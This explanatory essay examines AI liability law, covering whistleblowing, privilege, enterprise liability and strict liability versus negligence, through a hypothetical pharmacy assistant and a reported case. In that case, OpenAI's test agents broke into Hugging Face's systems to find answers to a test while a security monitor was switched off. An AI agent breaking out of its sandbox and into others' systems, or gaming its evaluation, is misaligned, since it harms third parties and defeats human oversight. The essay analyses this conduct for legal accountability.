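But the protection ends when there is an accident, which is when an employee has most to fear. For an AI developer, a similar rule would cover a tester who reports a dangerous answer before release, but not a support worker who realizes, after a patient is in hospital, that he ignored two complaints. This seems a reasonable compromise, because investigators will look into a serious accident anyway, but may never hear of a near miss unless someone reports it.

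### Safety documents in court

Making the company pay instead of the employee removes one reason for employees to stay silent, but it may also make managers reluctant to have problems put in writing. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A test report that lists weak results on drug interactions would help the patient prove that the developer knew of the danger.

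The threat of blame does sometimes stop people reporting problems. In 2014 the US car safety regulator published a 2008 General Motors training presentation that told staff to avoid dozens of words when writing about safety problems, including "defect" and "deathtrap". By 2014, GM had failed for about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. In 2023 the researchers Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. People who investigate data breaches told them that lawyers often discourage written reports or keep recommendations out of them, so the company's own security staff may not learn what went wrong.

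Companies involve lawyers in this way because of legal privilege, the right to keep some communications out of court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell the company's lawyers to help them advise the company. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that she saw an agent reach the internet, the conversation may be privileged, but a claimant can still ask her under oath what she saw. A separate rule gives some protection to documents prepared for a lawsuit. That protection usually fails if the company would have written much the same document anyway, which is why a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach.

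Ordinary safety reviews have little protection from disclosure in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to recognize a privilege for routine reviews done before an accident, partly because companies already have good reasons to conduct them. Congress has given hospitals a privilege for certain reports they send to approved patient safety organizations, but has not given AI developers a similar one.

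The law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 hospital staff who deal with risk and quality, and reported in 2013 that hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of lawsuits. Many also used the lawsuits to find problems that their own reporting systems had missed. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce a responsible AI developer's liability by helping it show that it took reasonable care. That should hold for a developer whose records show that it found and fixed problems, but one that found a problem and released the model anyway would be better off in court without the record.

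A broad privilege would encourage franker reports, but it could deprive the patient of the evidence she needs to prove negligence. The conflict is milder under strict liability, since she would not have to show what the developer knew. She might still want the documents to prove causation or support a claim for punitive damages.

### When AI staff speak up

An employee who reports a danger can also face retaliation even if she has done nothing wrong. Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, but they can't do so for an illegal reason. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has specifically protected frontier AI developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting that the company has broken the law's safety rules or poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic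 risk". This protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

"Catastrophic" here means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a tester worried about ibuprofen would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but cutting two weeks of testing to four days is not a crime. Many latent conditions are legal, and an employee who complains about one may have no protection.

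The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and in some circumstances it also protects people who go to the press. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 proposed federal protection for AI workers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that studied it.

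Korbak, Balesni and Wang say that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak says the company told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety groups, and that the accusation implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had looked at an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

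OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," it said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that each had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The leader also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, made in a letter, that the company keep working with outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor its models.

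Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and the three have an interest in denying them. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. An AI developer needs to keep some information secret, and working on safety should not exempt an employee who mishandles it from discipline.

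The three also say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. So far, the public evidence for that comes from them. But whoever is right, colleagues who don't know which rule the three are accused of breaking can't easily tell what is still safe to say. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by describing the alleged violations in enough detail for staff to know what is prohibited, or by letting someone independent review the evidence.

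If the three sued, SB 53 might not help them much, because it protects reports to managers and public authorities, and METR is neither. Even if Korbak could prove that OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, he would still need to show that he had also raised a protected concern with a manager or public authority, and that this contributed to his dismissal.

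## How does making the whole company answerable change its behaviour?

A company that has to pay for the harm its staff cause has a reason to find out what they do and change it. Economists now treat this incentive as the main purpose of company liability. The rule is much older than that explanation, and many of its early supporters cared more about compensating injured people.

### From masters to manufacturers

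By about 1700, English judges were making masters pay for wrongs that their servants committed at work. This became vicarious liability, which had a large gap. In the nineteenth century, a worker injured by a careless colleague usually could not claim from the employer, because judges assumed he had accepted that risk with the job. Between 1911 and 1920, most American states closed this gap with workers' compensation laws. The employer pays fixed benefits for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue the employer in tort.

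Keating's *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* begins its history of the idea with these laws. According to Keating, the law professor Jeremiah Smith saw them as a challenge to the rest of tort law. If a boiler exploded, the factory owed money to the worker standing beside it, but a passer-by hurt in the same explosion had to prove that someone had been careless.

The best-known American argument for removing that difference came from *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a California waitress, was injured when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in her hand. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages, according to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*. She sued the bottling company for negligence, and a jury awarded her $2,900. The California Supreme Court upheld the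 award, allowing the jury to infer negligence from the accident itself.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the company should pay even if nobody had been careless. He argued that a manufacturer can foresee and guard against some dangers that its customers can't. It can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, whereas a single injury might ruin the person who suffers it. Under his approach, a court would not need to know whether someone on the bottling line had put too much gas in the bottle or missed a flaw in the glass.

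In 1963 Traynor wrote the opinion in which the same court adopted strict liability for defective products, and other states soon followed. The legal scholar George Priest argued in the 1980s that the states moved so fast because leading law professors, mainly Fleming James, Friedrich Kessler and William Prosser, had already agreed on enterprise liability. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) defends that history against later critics. Priest disliked what he had found because he thought the professors' reasons set no natural limit on liability, since a manufacturer can also insure against injuries that no defect caused.

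Keating, who discusses Priest's attack in *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability* (2017), defends enterprise liability as fair. He argues that the people who gain from a risky activity, as owners or customers, should share the cost of the injuries it predictably causes, because it is unfair to leave the whole loss with whoever happened to be hurt. By this argument, the patient in the pharmacy case should get her money even if paying her makes nobody more careful.

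### When it matters who gets the bill

Sometimes it makes no difference whether the company or the employee is liable. Suppose an engineer has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million injury, an expected cost of $10,000. If she is liable and can afford to pay, she will ask for another $10,000 in salary or for a promise that the company will cover her. If the company is liable, it can offer her a lower salary or have her agree to reimburse it. Either way, the two of them together bear the same expected cost and have the same reason to avoid the accident.

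*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) explains when this stops being true. The first case is an employee who can't pay the full damages. If the engineer has only $50,000, she and the company together expect to pay $500 when the law holds her liable, and the patient expects to bear the other $9,500. The company then has a reason to give its riskiest work to people with no savings. Making the company liable adds the $9,500 to its expected costs.

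In the second case, bargaining costs too much. Few engineers and employers will negotiate over an unlikely accident, and Sykes notes that employers very rarely sue their own staff to recover what they have paid. The loss therefore tends to stay with whoever the law first holds liable. A company can usually bear it better than an employee can, because it can insure its whole staff under one policy and its shareholders each lose only a little.

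Lewis Kornhauser had reached similar conclusions in 1982. According to *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), he also identified a problem of "multiple agents", which is close to the problem of many hands. An outsider may find it extremely expensive to discover which of a company's employees caused an injury, but the company can often find out more cheaply. Even if it can't, it can train everyone better or hire more selectively.

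How much a liable company can do to prevent harm depends on how well it can monitor its employees. When a manager can easily observe how carefully someone works, she can order more care and dismiss anyone who refuses. If she can observe only whether an accident happened, she has to tie pay to accidents, and staff will want higher wages for bearing that risk. Sykes warns that making an employer liable for people it can't monitor may reduce safety, because those employees no longer expect to pay damages themselves.

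AI developers are better placed than many employers to check their staff's work, since much of it leaves a record, but the record doesn't always reveal the risk. A colleague could read the code for the engineer's data filter and not notice that it would throw out tables of drug interactions.

### From the bill to the release date

Individual managers with deadlines decide to cut tests short, so holding the company liable changes their decisions only if the expected cost affects them in some way.

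The change starts with the company's estimate of how much harm it will have to pay for. The ten days of medical testing that the manager cut would have cost $300,000 and prevented an average of $2 million worth of injuries. If the developer expects to pay for all of those injuries, its lawyers or insurer should tell management to restore the tests. If it expects only one injured patient in ten to sue successfully, the tests would save it $200,000, which is less than they cost. The testing makes commercial sense only if the developer expects to pay for at least 15% of the harm.

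The estimate then has to be charged to the right budget. In many companies the legal department pays claims, while the product team pays for testing. A product manager who cuts the tests therefore appears to have saved $300,000, and the loss comes out of the legal department's budget a year later. Senior management can correct this by charging expected claims to the product, as some employers already charge each department for its injury insurance.

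Pay and promotion can undo all of this. If the manager's bonus depends on launching by the end of the quarter, she will probably launch. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite evidence that certain corporate crimes are more common where pay depends heavily on short-run profits. They suggest tying pay to long-run profits, which are net of any penalties the company has paid. That works less well when staff change jobs often, or when the company can't tell who was responsible. If it can't tell, someone may get a raise when a shortcut works and lose nothing when it goes wrong.

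The company can also add checks that make harm harder to cause. Arlen and Kraakman's examples include strict accounting for chemical waste and outside lawyers who review a company's financial disclosures. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a release review by someone with the power to block the release. It matters whom the reviewer works for. Thiokol's engineers were supposed to be a check before the Challenger launch, but their managers overruled them within half an hour.

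Finally, the company includes the expected cost of liability in its price. If the assistant is still expensive to insure after reasonable testing, the pharmacy may charge for it, restrict it to questions about opening hours, or drop it.

Courts would find it hard to order most of these changes directly, because a judge can't easily tell a bonus plan that rewards good work from one that rewards shortcuts. Making the company pay damages avoids this problem, since managers can choose whichever change is cheapest. The weakness of this approach is that, as Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge, managers of a company with many shareholders bear much of the burden of prevention but do not directly pay the company's damages.

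### When it pays not to look

In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), law professor Jennifer Arlen argued that company liability can discourage a company from monitoring its own staff, because whatever the monitoring uncovers may increase what the company has to pay.

Suppose ten employees a year sign off a safety check they haven't done. Each false signature does $20,000 of harm, the authorities discover one in five, and the company pays a $100,000 penalty for each one they discover. The company expects to pay 10 × 20% × $100,000 = $200,000 a year. Auditing the checks would deter three of the ten employees, but it would also leave evidence, raising the chance that the authorities discover each remaining case to 50%. The company would then expect to pay 7 × 50% × $100,000 = $350,000, plus the cost of the audits, so it has a financial reason not to audit.

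A bigger penalty doesn't make the audits worthwhile for the company. With *n* wrongs, a probability *p* of discovery and a penalty *F*, the company expects to pay *n* × *p* × *F*. Auditing raises *n* × *p* from 2 to 3.5, so a larger *F* only widens the gap between what the company expects to pay with audits and without them. The audits would save the company money only if they reduced the number of false signatures below four.

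Ordinary damages can have the same effect. If the company merely compensated each victim whose case was discovered, it would pay 40 without audits and 70 with them.

The problem arises only when a company's own checks make harm easier to trace to the company. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, people could identify the car as Uber's without the company's help. Reviewing the drivers' recordings would have made crashes less likely without making them easier to trace to Uber. But a patient with internal bleeding may never connect it with something the chat assistant on a pharmacy's website told her. If the pharmacy audits its old conversations, it may create the only evidence that links the two.

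California's case against OpenAI could similarly discourage developers from keeping track of when they lose control of their AI systems. If a court counts each alleged loss of control as a separate violation, a developer that counts these incidents carefully will owe more than one that doesn't count them, though the sums are small.

### A discount for honesty

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to penalize companies less if they monitor properly and report what they find. The lower penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of discovery under good monitoring. In the example, that is 20 ÷ 50% = 40.

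| | No audits | Audits and reports |
|---|---|---|
| False signatures per year | 10 | 7 |
| Chance that each comes to light | 20% | 50% |
| Expected cost with a penalty of 100 for everyone | 200 | 350 |
| Expected cost with a penalty of 40 for companies that audit and report | 200 | 140 |

Audits now save the company 60, which equals the harm that the three wrongs they prevent would have done. The company will pay for the audits if they cost less than 60, which is also what society would want.

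The company still has to report what it finds. Suppose an audit turns up a false signature that the authorities have only a 20% chance of discovering on their own. If reporting it costs 40 and the penalty for concealing it is 100, the company keeps quiet, because concealment costs only 20 on average. The penalty for concealment has to be above 200 before reporting becomes cheaper.

The discount also makes a company's threats more believable. Arlen and Kraakman describe a brokerage firm that says it records its brokers' calls. The brokers can't tell whether anyone listens, so once they believe the threat, the firm can save money by not listening. Brokers who realize this will ignore the threat, but they have more reason to believe it if the firm loses its discount when it doesn't listen. Under such a rule, Uber's drivers could have known that somebody was likely to review the recordings.

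Using this for AI accidents is difficult for two reasons. First, Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, though they expect the same basic structure to suit accidents under strict liability. Second, a court can't take the discount out of the patient's compensation, because her hospital bill is the same however well the developer monitored. One solution, close to a combination they mention, is that the company always compensates the victim and the state adds a fine if the company failed to monitor or report. Somebody then has to decide what proper monitoring is. If the standard is too low, companies will do too little, and if it is too high, they will pay for audits that aren't worth their cost.

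American prosecutors already use a version of this approach. According to Arlen (2022), federal authorities combine broad corporate liability with rewards for companies that report themselves and cooperate fully, and have reached more criminal settlements with large companies than authorities in any other country. Coffee (2022) thinks the system mostly fails. He writes that companies rarely report themselves, even record fines seldom affect share prices, and courts give generous credit for compliance programmes that didn't work. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, Arlen warned that companies would stop cooperating if prosecutors always applied the full penalty.

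They could both be right. In the example, a company would not report its misconduct to cut its penalty from 100 to 40, but it would to cut it from 250 to 40. If companies can easily absorb the full penalty, as Coffee believes, few will report to avoid it. The evidence on both sides is indirect, because neither the number of settlements nor the movement of share prices measures how much misconduct the system prevents.

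Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that holding a company liable also helps establish among its staff that the conduct is wrong, a possible effect that these calculations leave out. If so, even a modest penalty might influence an engineer who pays none of it.

### Fault without a guilty individual

Vicarious liability still requires the patient to find a careless employee, and she may not be able to. Courts and legislators have developed ways to judge the organization itself.

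The simplest way to make the whole company answerable is a claim of direct negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student lost his leg after a doctor put a badly fitted cast on it. The Illinois Supreme Court let a jury blame the hospital as well as its staff, for having too few trained nurses to notice that the leg was dying and for not requiring another doctor to review the treatment. A lawyer for the pharmacy patient could similarly argue that the developer was negligent because it had no procedure for telling its testers what the data team had removed.

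Kraakman thinks the company in such cases is still paying for people's mistakes, namely its managers' failure to supervise. Petrin, in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026), prefers instead to ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care, which it might fail to do even if nobody in it did anything wrong. He expects this approach to matter more as AI systems take over work in which a court could once have found a human error. He writes that American courts have partly accepted the idea, but that in Britain and Canada a company's liability still depends on attributing some person's wrong to it.

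It is harder to show that an organization knew something. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The law required banks to report cash withdrawals above that amount, and the bank was guilty only if it had wilfully failed to do so. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the bank's employees knew, so that if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew the rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

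This "collective knowledge" doctrine removes one advantage of keeping departments apart. But courts can combine employees' knowledge more easily than their intentions. In a 2010 fraud case against a government contractor, another federal appeals court refused to let a jury infer a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. The doctrine also applies only within a single company. The developer's staff knew about the weak results on drug interactions and the pharmacy's staff knew that the filter was off, but a court can't combine what the two firms knew.

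Britain changed its criminal law after a ferry disaster. In March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore had dismissed the request. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Yet the manslaughter case against the company failed in 1990, because prosecutors had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" and could not.

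Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, prosecutors no longer need such a person. They must prove that the way an organization managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organization encouraged the failure. Vaughan studied attitudes and practices of this kind at NASA.

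The Act keeps part of the old problem, though, because a company can be convicted only if the way senior management ran its activities was a substantial element in the failure. This is easiest to prove in a small firm whose boss makes every decision. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees and had let a young geologist work alone in an unsupported trench. The judge fined it £385,000. If the pharmacy patient had died, a prosecutor would have to show that a series of ordinary compromises amounted to a gross failure by senior people, and would probably lose.

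### Workers' compensation for AI injuries

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), would make the makers and deployers of AI systems pay for all physical injuries that arise from using them, without any inquiry into fault. He sets three conditions:

- The company can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to liability.
- Consumers won't reduce it themselves. They misjudge risks, and their health insurers don't charge them more for using a dangerous product.
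- The remaining injuries are separate misfortunes that an insurer can cover, as opposed to one large loss that hits everyone at once.

Financial advice fails the third condition. An AI adviser's customers may all lose money in the same market crash, and a company that had to cover their losses would be insuring them against the crash. Logue would therefore keep existing duties for financial and legal AI. His proposal also excludes Hugging Face's losses, since nobody was physically hurt.

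The pharmacy patient's case fits the first two conditions well. Her health insurer doesn't ask whether she consults chatbots, and the developer can test for drug interactions far more easily than she can learn pharmacology. The third condition is less secure. If one update removes warnings from a model that serves millions of people, many of them may be injured in the same week. Unlike most car accidents, these injuries would share a single cause.

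Logue made a similar case for carmakers in an article for the Cato Institute. For AI, he proposes a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits, decisions by an agency and no right to sue under state tort law for the injuries it covers. A patient would get paid faster and wouldn't have to prove what happened inside either company. But the developer's incentive to prevent harm would also depend on the size of the benefits, and Escola's $42.60 shows how low they can be.

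Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict enterprise liability can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Customers pay for the company's liability insurance through the price of the product, and this can cost them much more than covering the same injuries with their own insurance. Suppose that each year strict liability prevents $3 worth of injuries per customer and provides cover that her own insurer would have sold her for $2, but adds $10 to the price. She is $5 worse off. His conclusion depends on the real figures, and nobody has them yet for most uses of AI. The objection is also weaker for bystanders, who don't buy the product, and Logue's fixed benefits and simpler procedure should reduce the extra cost.

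### Algorithms as employees

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. The company would then be vicariously liable for harm the algorithm causes, as it would be if a human employee had caused it. Without this rule, he argues, a company can reduce its liability by replacing people with software.

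This would help the pharmacy patient a great deal. A human pharmacist who told someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen would have been careless, and the pharmacy would have to pay. If a court judged the assistant's answer the same way, the patient could prove her case by showing the answer, without knowing about the filter, the raters or the four days of testing.

The case of OpenAI's agents would be less simple, because OpenAI might argue that they had acted on their own, like an employee pursuing his own ends. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) rejects that defence for AI in general, because an AI agent has no private life and exists only to carry out tasks for others. The facts also favour Hugging Face. The agents broke in to find answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, and employers can be liable even for staff who break company rules while trying to do their jobs.

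A more basic objection, from the English legal statement, is that software can't commit a wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes to solve this by giving AI agents legal duties of their own, so that courts could consider what an AI system did without pretending that a human had done it. That would be a large change to the law, and courts would still have to decide what a careful AI agent would have done. They could start with the human standard for questions that professionals already answer, but there is no obvious human standard for an agent that tries thousands of ways out of a sandbox.

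Petrin doubts the change is needed. He thinks lawyers can nearly always trace the harm to a company's own failure in design, testing, warnings or supervision. He sees a gap only where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or where an offence requires intent or knowledge that no person or company had. He is probably right that a well-funded claimant could usually find the failure. But the patient would have to pay lawyers and experts to search two companies' records for it, and Diamantis's rule would let her sue without that search.

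## Does strict liability buy more safety than negligence?

If the patient had to prove only that the assistant's advice injured her, she could skip the search through two companies' records and would be more likely to be compensated. But the assistant might not be any safer, and in the simplest economic model it would be exactly as safe as under negligence.

### Why the two rules can produce the same care

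Suppose a company spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and *L* is the harm an accident does. Extra care makes an accident less likely, but each dollar helps less than the one before. Care and expected harm together cost society

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*

This total is lowest at some level of care *k*, where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

−*p*′(*k*) · *L* = 1

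Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and for every accident. Its costs equal society's, so it spends *k*.

Suppose that under negligence the court knows *k* and treats any company that spends less as careless. A company that spends *k* owes no damages. A company that spends a smaller amount *x* has an expected cost of *x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*. That is at least *k* + *p*(*k*) · *L*, because *k* minimizes the sum, so it is more than the *k* the company would have paid by complying. Spending more than *k* gains the company nothing, so it spends *k*, as it does under strict liability.

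In the pharmacy case, the developer would run the full two weeks of medical tests under either rule, but would not add six more months of testing that cost far more than the injuries it prevented. The rules differ in who bears the cost of the injuries that still happen, which is the developer under strict liability and the patients under negligence.

### How much of a risky activity to do

That difference matters when a company can choose how much to do as well as how carefully to do it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of a careful driver who still has a small chance of hitting a pedestrian. Under negligence he won't have to pay damages, so he ignores that chance when deciding whether to go for a drive on a whim. Under strict liability he goes only if the drive is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay.

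Let *s* be how often a company does an activity and *B*(*s*) its gain from doing so, and let *k* and *p*(*k*) · *L* now be the cost of care and the expected harm each time. Under negligence, a careful company expands until *B*′(*s*) = *k*. Under strict liability it stops earlier, at *B*′(*s*) = *k* + *p*(*k*) · *L*. Suppose a careful answer about medicines costs a pharmacy 1 cent, earns it 3 cents in goodwill and still does 4 cents of harm on average. Under negligence, the pharmacy gains 2 cents per answer while its customers lose 4. Under strict liability, it would lose 2 cents per answer, so it would send the question to a human pharmacist.

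Perrow thinks some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. For these systems, the most important effect of strict liability may be that it gives even careful companies a reason to use them less, which negligence does not.

Customers who know the risk can sometimes limit an activity themselves. If diners know how often restaurant food makes people ill, they treat the risk as part of the price, and Shavell finds that they eat out the right amount under either rule. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often under negligence but not under strict liability, because the bill then includes the cost of compensating them. Shavell adds that this works only for losses that money can compensate, and internal bleeding can be fatal. The pharmacy's assistant is also free, so its customers would see no price rise. Strict liability would have to work by changing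 which questions the pharmacy lets the assistant answer.

Victims may take fewer precautions if they expect compensation, so courts usually reduce or refuse damages when the claimant was careless. In Shavell's model, this defence is enough to make pedestrians cross the road carefully, but they still walk too much, just as careful drivers drive too much under negligence. He proves that no rule based only on each side's care and the harm done can correct both problems, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The better rule depends on whose activity it is more important to reduce.

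This counts in favour of strict liability in the pharmacy case, since the patient can do little about the risk except not ask. The problem is more serious in cybersecurity. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled an AI service that both attackers and defenders buy. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensating the targets weakens their defences and raises the attackers' profits. Weaknesses on Hugging Face's side helped OpenAI's agents get in, so a court that applied strict liability to that break-in would have good reason to keep the defence.

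### A precaution that no court can see

Shavell assumed, for simplicity, that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care. When they can't, strict liability and negligence no longer produce the same level of care.

Suppose a developer's product has a 20% chance of doing $100 million of harm. Testing costs $4 million and lowers the chance by 8 percentage points. A slower release schedule, which gives staff time to notice what their colleagues have missed, costs $3 million and lowers it by another 6 points. A court can tell whether the developer ran the tests, but not whether the schedule was too fast.

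| What the developer does | Spending on safety | Expected harm | Total cost, all paid by the developer under strict liability | What the developer pays if the court checks only testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Slower schedule only | 3 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Testing only | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 13 | 7 |

*All amounts are in millions of dollars.*

Under strict liability the developer runs the tests and slows down, because doing both gives it the lowest total cost, $13 million. Under negligence it only runs the tests, since slowing down would cost it another $3 million and save it nothing. Society is $3 million worse off than under strict liability, and the people the product injures bear an average of $12 million in losses. If the court could see both precautions, it would require both. The developer would comply at a cost of $7 million, and the two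 rules would again produce the same care.

The gap is likely to be widest for harms with many causes, because many of the precautions against them are hard to see. A court could check whether the developer had tested for drug interactions and whether the pharmacy's medical filter was on. It would struggle to identify the meeting where the data engineer might have mentioned his missing tables, or the spare week when someone might have asked why the medical scores had dropped. Strict liability gives the developer's managers a reason to look for these missed chances, because the developer can be liable even if the patient's lawyers never find them.

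But the managers also have to estimate the benefit correctly. If they think a slower schedule would lower the risk by 2 points when it would lower it by 6, they will expect to spend $3 million to save $2 million, and won't slow down under either rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies keenest to release models may be the ones that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. A regulator can impose an outsider's judgement on an overconfident developer. A court in a negligence case can too, but only about precautions it can see.

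A negligence rule can also lead companies to buy the wrong precautions. Suppose the developer has run its tests and could pay a consultant $1 million for a report that prevents no accidents but makes a court 10 percentage points less likely to find the developer careless. If $12 million of expected harm remains, the report reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by $1.2 million, so the developer buys it. Under strict liability, the report would not reduce those damages.

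In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that courts in negligence cases examine only a narrow set of a defendant's choices. He points out that when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have driven a lighter car. Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all, given how little anyone knows about making such systems safe.

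He may underestimate the courts. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* was willing to find a whole industry careless, and Ramakrishnan expects judges to examine a developer's deliberate release decisions. But a claimant usually has to name a precaution and persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have taken it. She can hardly do that for a safety technique nobody has invented yet, so negligence gives developers less reason than strict liability does to invent one.

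### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts in England and America have long applied strict liability to a short list of dangerous activities. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had collected something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026), business law professor Deven Desai argues that a lawyer could use this reasoning against a company that loses control of AI software it meant to keep in a sandbox. He thinks AI companies' own warnings, such as the pages of risks in Anthropic's filing to go public, would strengthen the case.

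Modern American courts often follow the Third Restatement, an influential summary of tort law by the American Law Institute. Its test for strict liability requires that an activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that the activity not be in common usage.

One of these requirements would be hard to meet in each case. The pharmacy's assistant is a chat assistant, a kind of product millions of people use, so it would be hard to call its use uncommon, even though the patient suffered a physical injury. Few companies run hacking agents without safeguards, as OpenAI did in its tests, but the harm was Hugging Face's loss of data, and nobody was hurt. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the OpenAI case a "perfect example" of a danger that no safeguard can fully remove. He concedes that courts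 have traditionally required a risk of physical harm. He thinks they could extend the doctrine, especially where an attack on computers also causes physical damage, and that state legislatures could extend it too.

A court might also reject strict liability if it decides that reasonable care is enough to control the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to make the company that shipped it strictly liable, because careful handling and maintenance could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could make a similar argument. By its own estimate, the monitor it had not been running would have alerted its security team before the break-in. This suggests that reasonable care could have controlled the risk, which weakens the case for strict liability. But it is also evidence that OpenAI was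 negligent, so Hugging Face would have less need for strict liability.

Whether strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies to AI depends largely on how a court describes the activity. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that only a few firms develop frontier models, which makes development an uncommon activity. They also note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold. This would make it hard to use the doctrine against a developer whose customers already have its model.

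Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability should not require the activity to be uncommon. His argument is persuasive if the aim is deterrence. As more people take up a dangerous activity, it does more harm in total, yet the present rule makes it harder for victims to rely on strict liability.

### When is a bad answer a defect?

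The patient could instead sue over a defective product, if a court accepted that the assistant was a product. Liability would be fully strict only if she could show a manufacturing defect, meaning that the item that hurt her departed from its maker's design. A weak spot in one Coca-Cola bottle would qualify, however careful the factory was. Manufacturing defects are rare in AI because every copy of a model is normally the same. If the assistant gives dangerous advice, the defect is probably in its design or its warnings.

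For several decades American manufacturers could face strict liability for bad designs too. But as the AI policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the Third Restatement's 1998 volume on products replaced this with a "risk-utility" test that is more like negligence. Under that test, a claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The patient could propose the medical filter, although the pharmacy would reply that it blocked too many harmless questions. She couldn't propose a slower schedule, because a schedule isn't a feature of the product. She would have to show what the developer would have built with more time. Precautions that a court can't see in a negligence case are therefore hard to use under this test as well.

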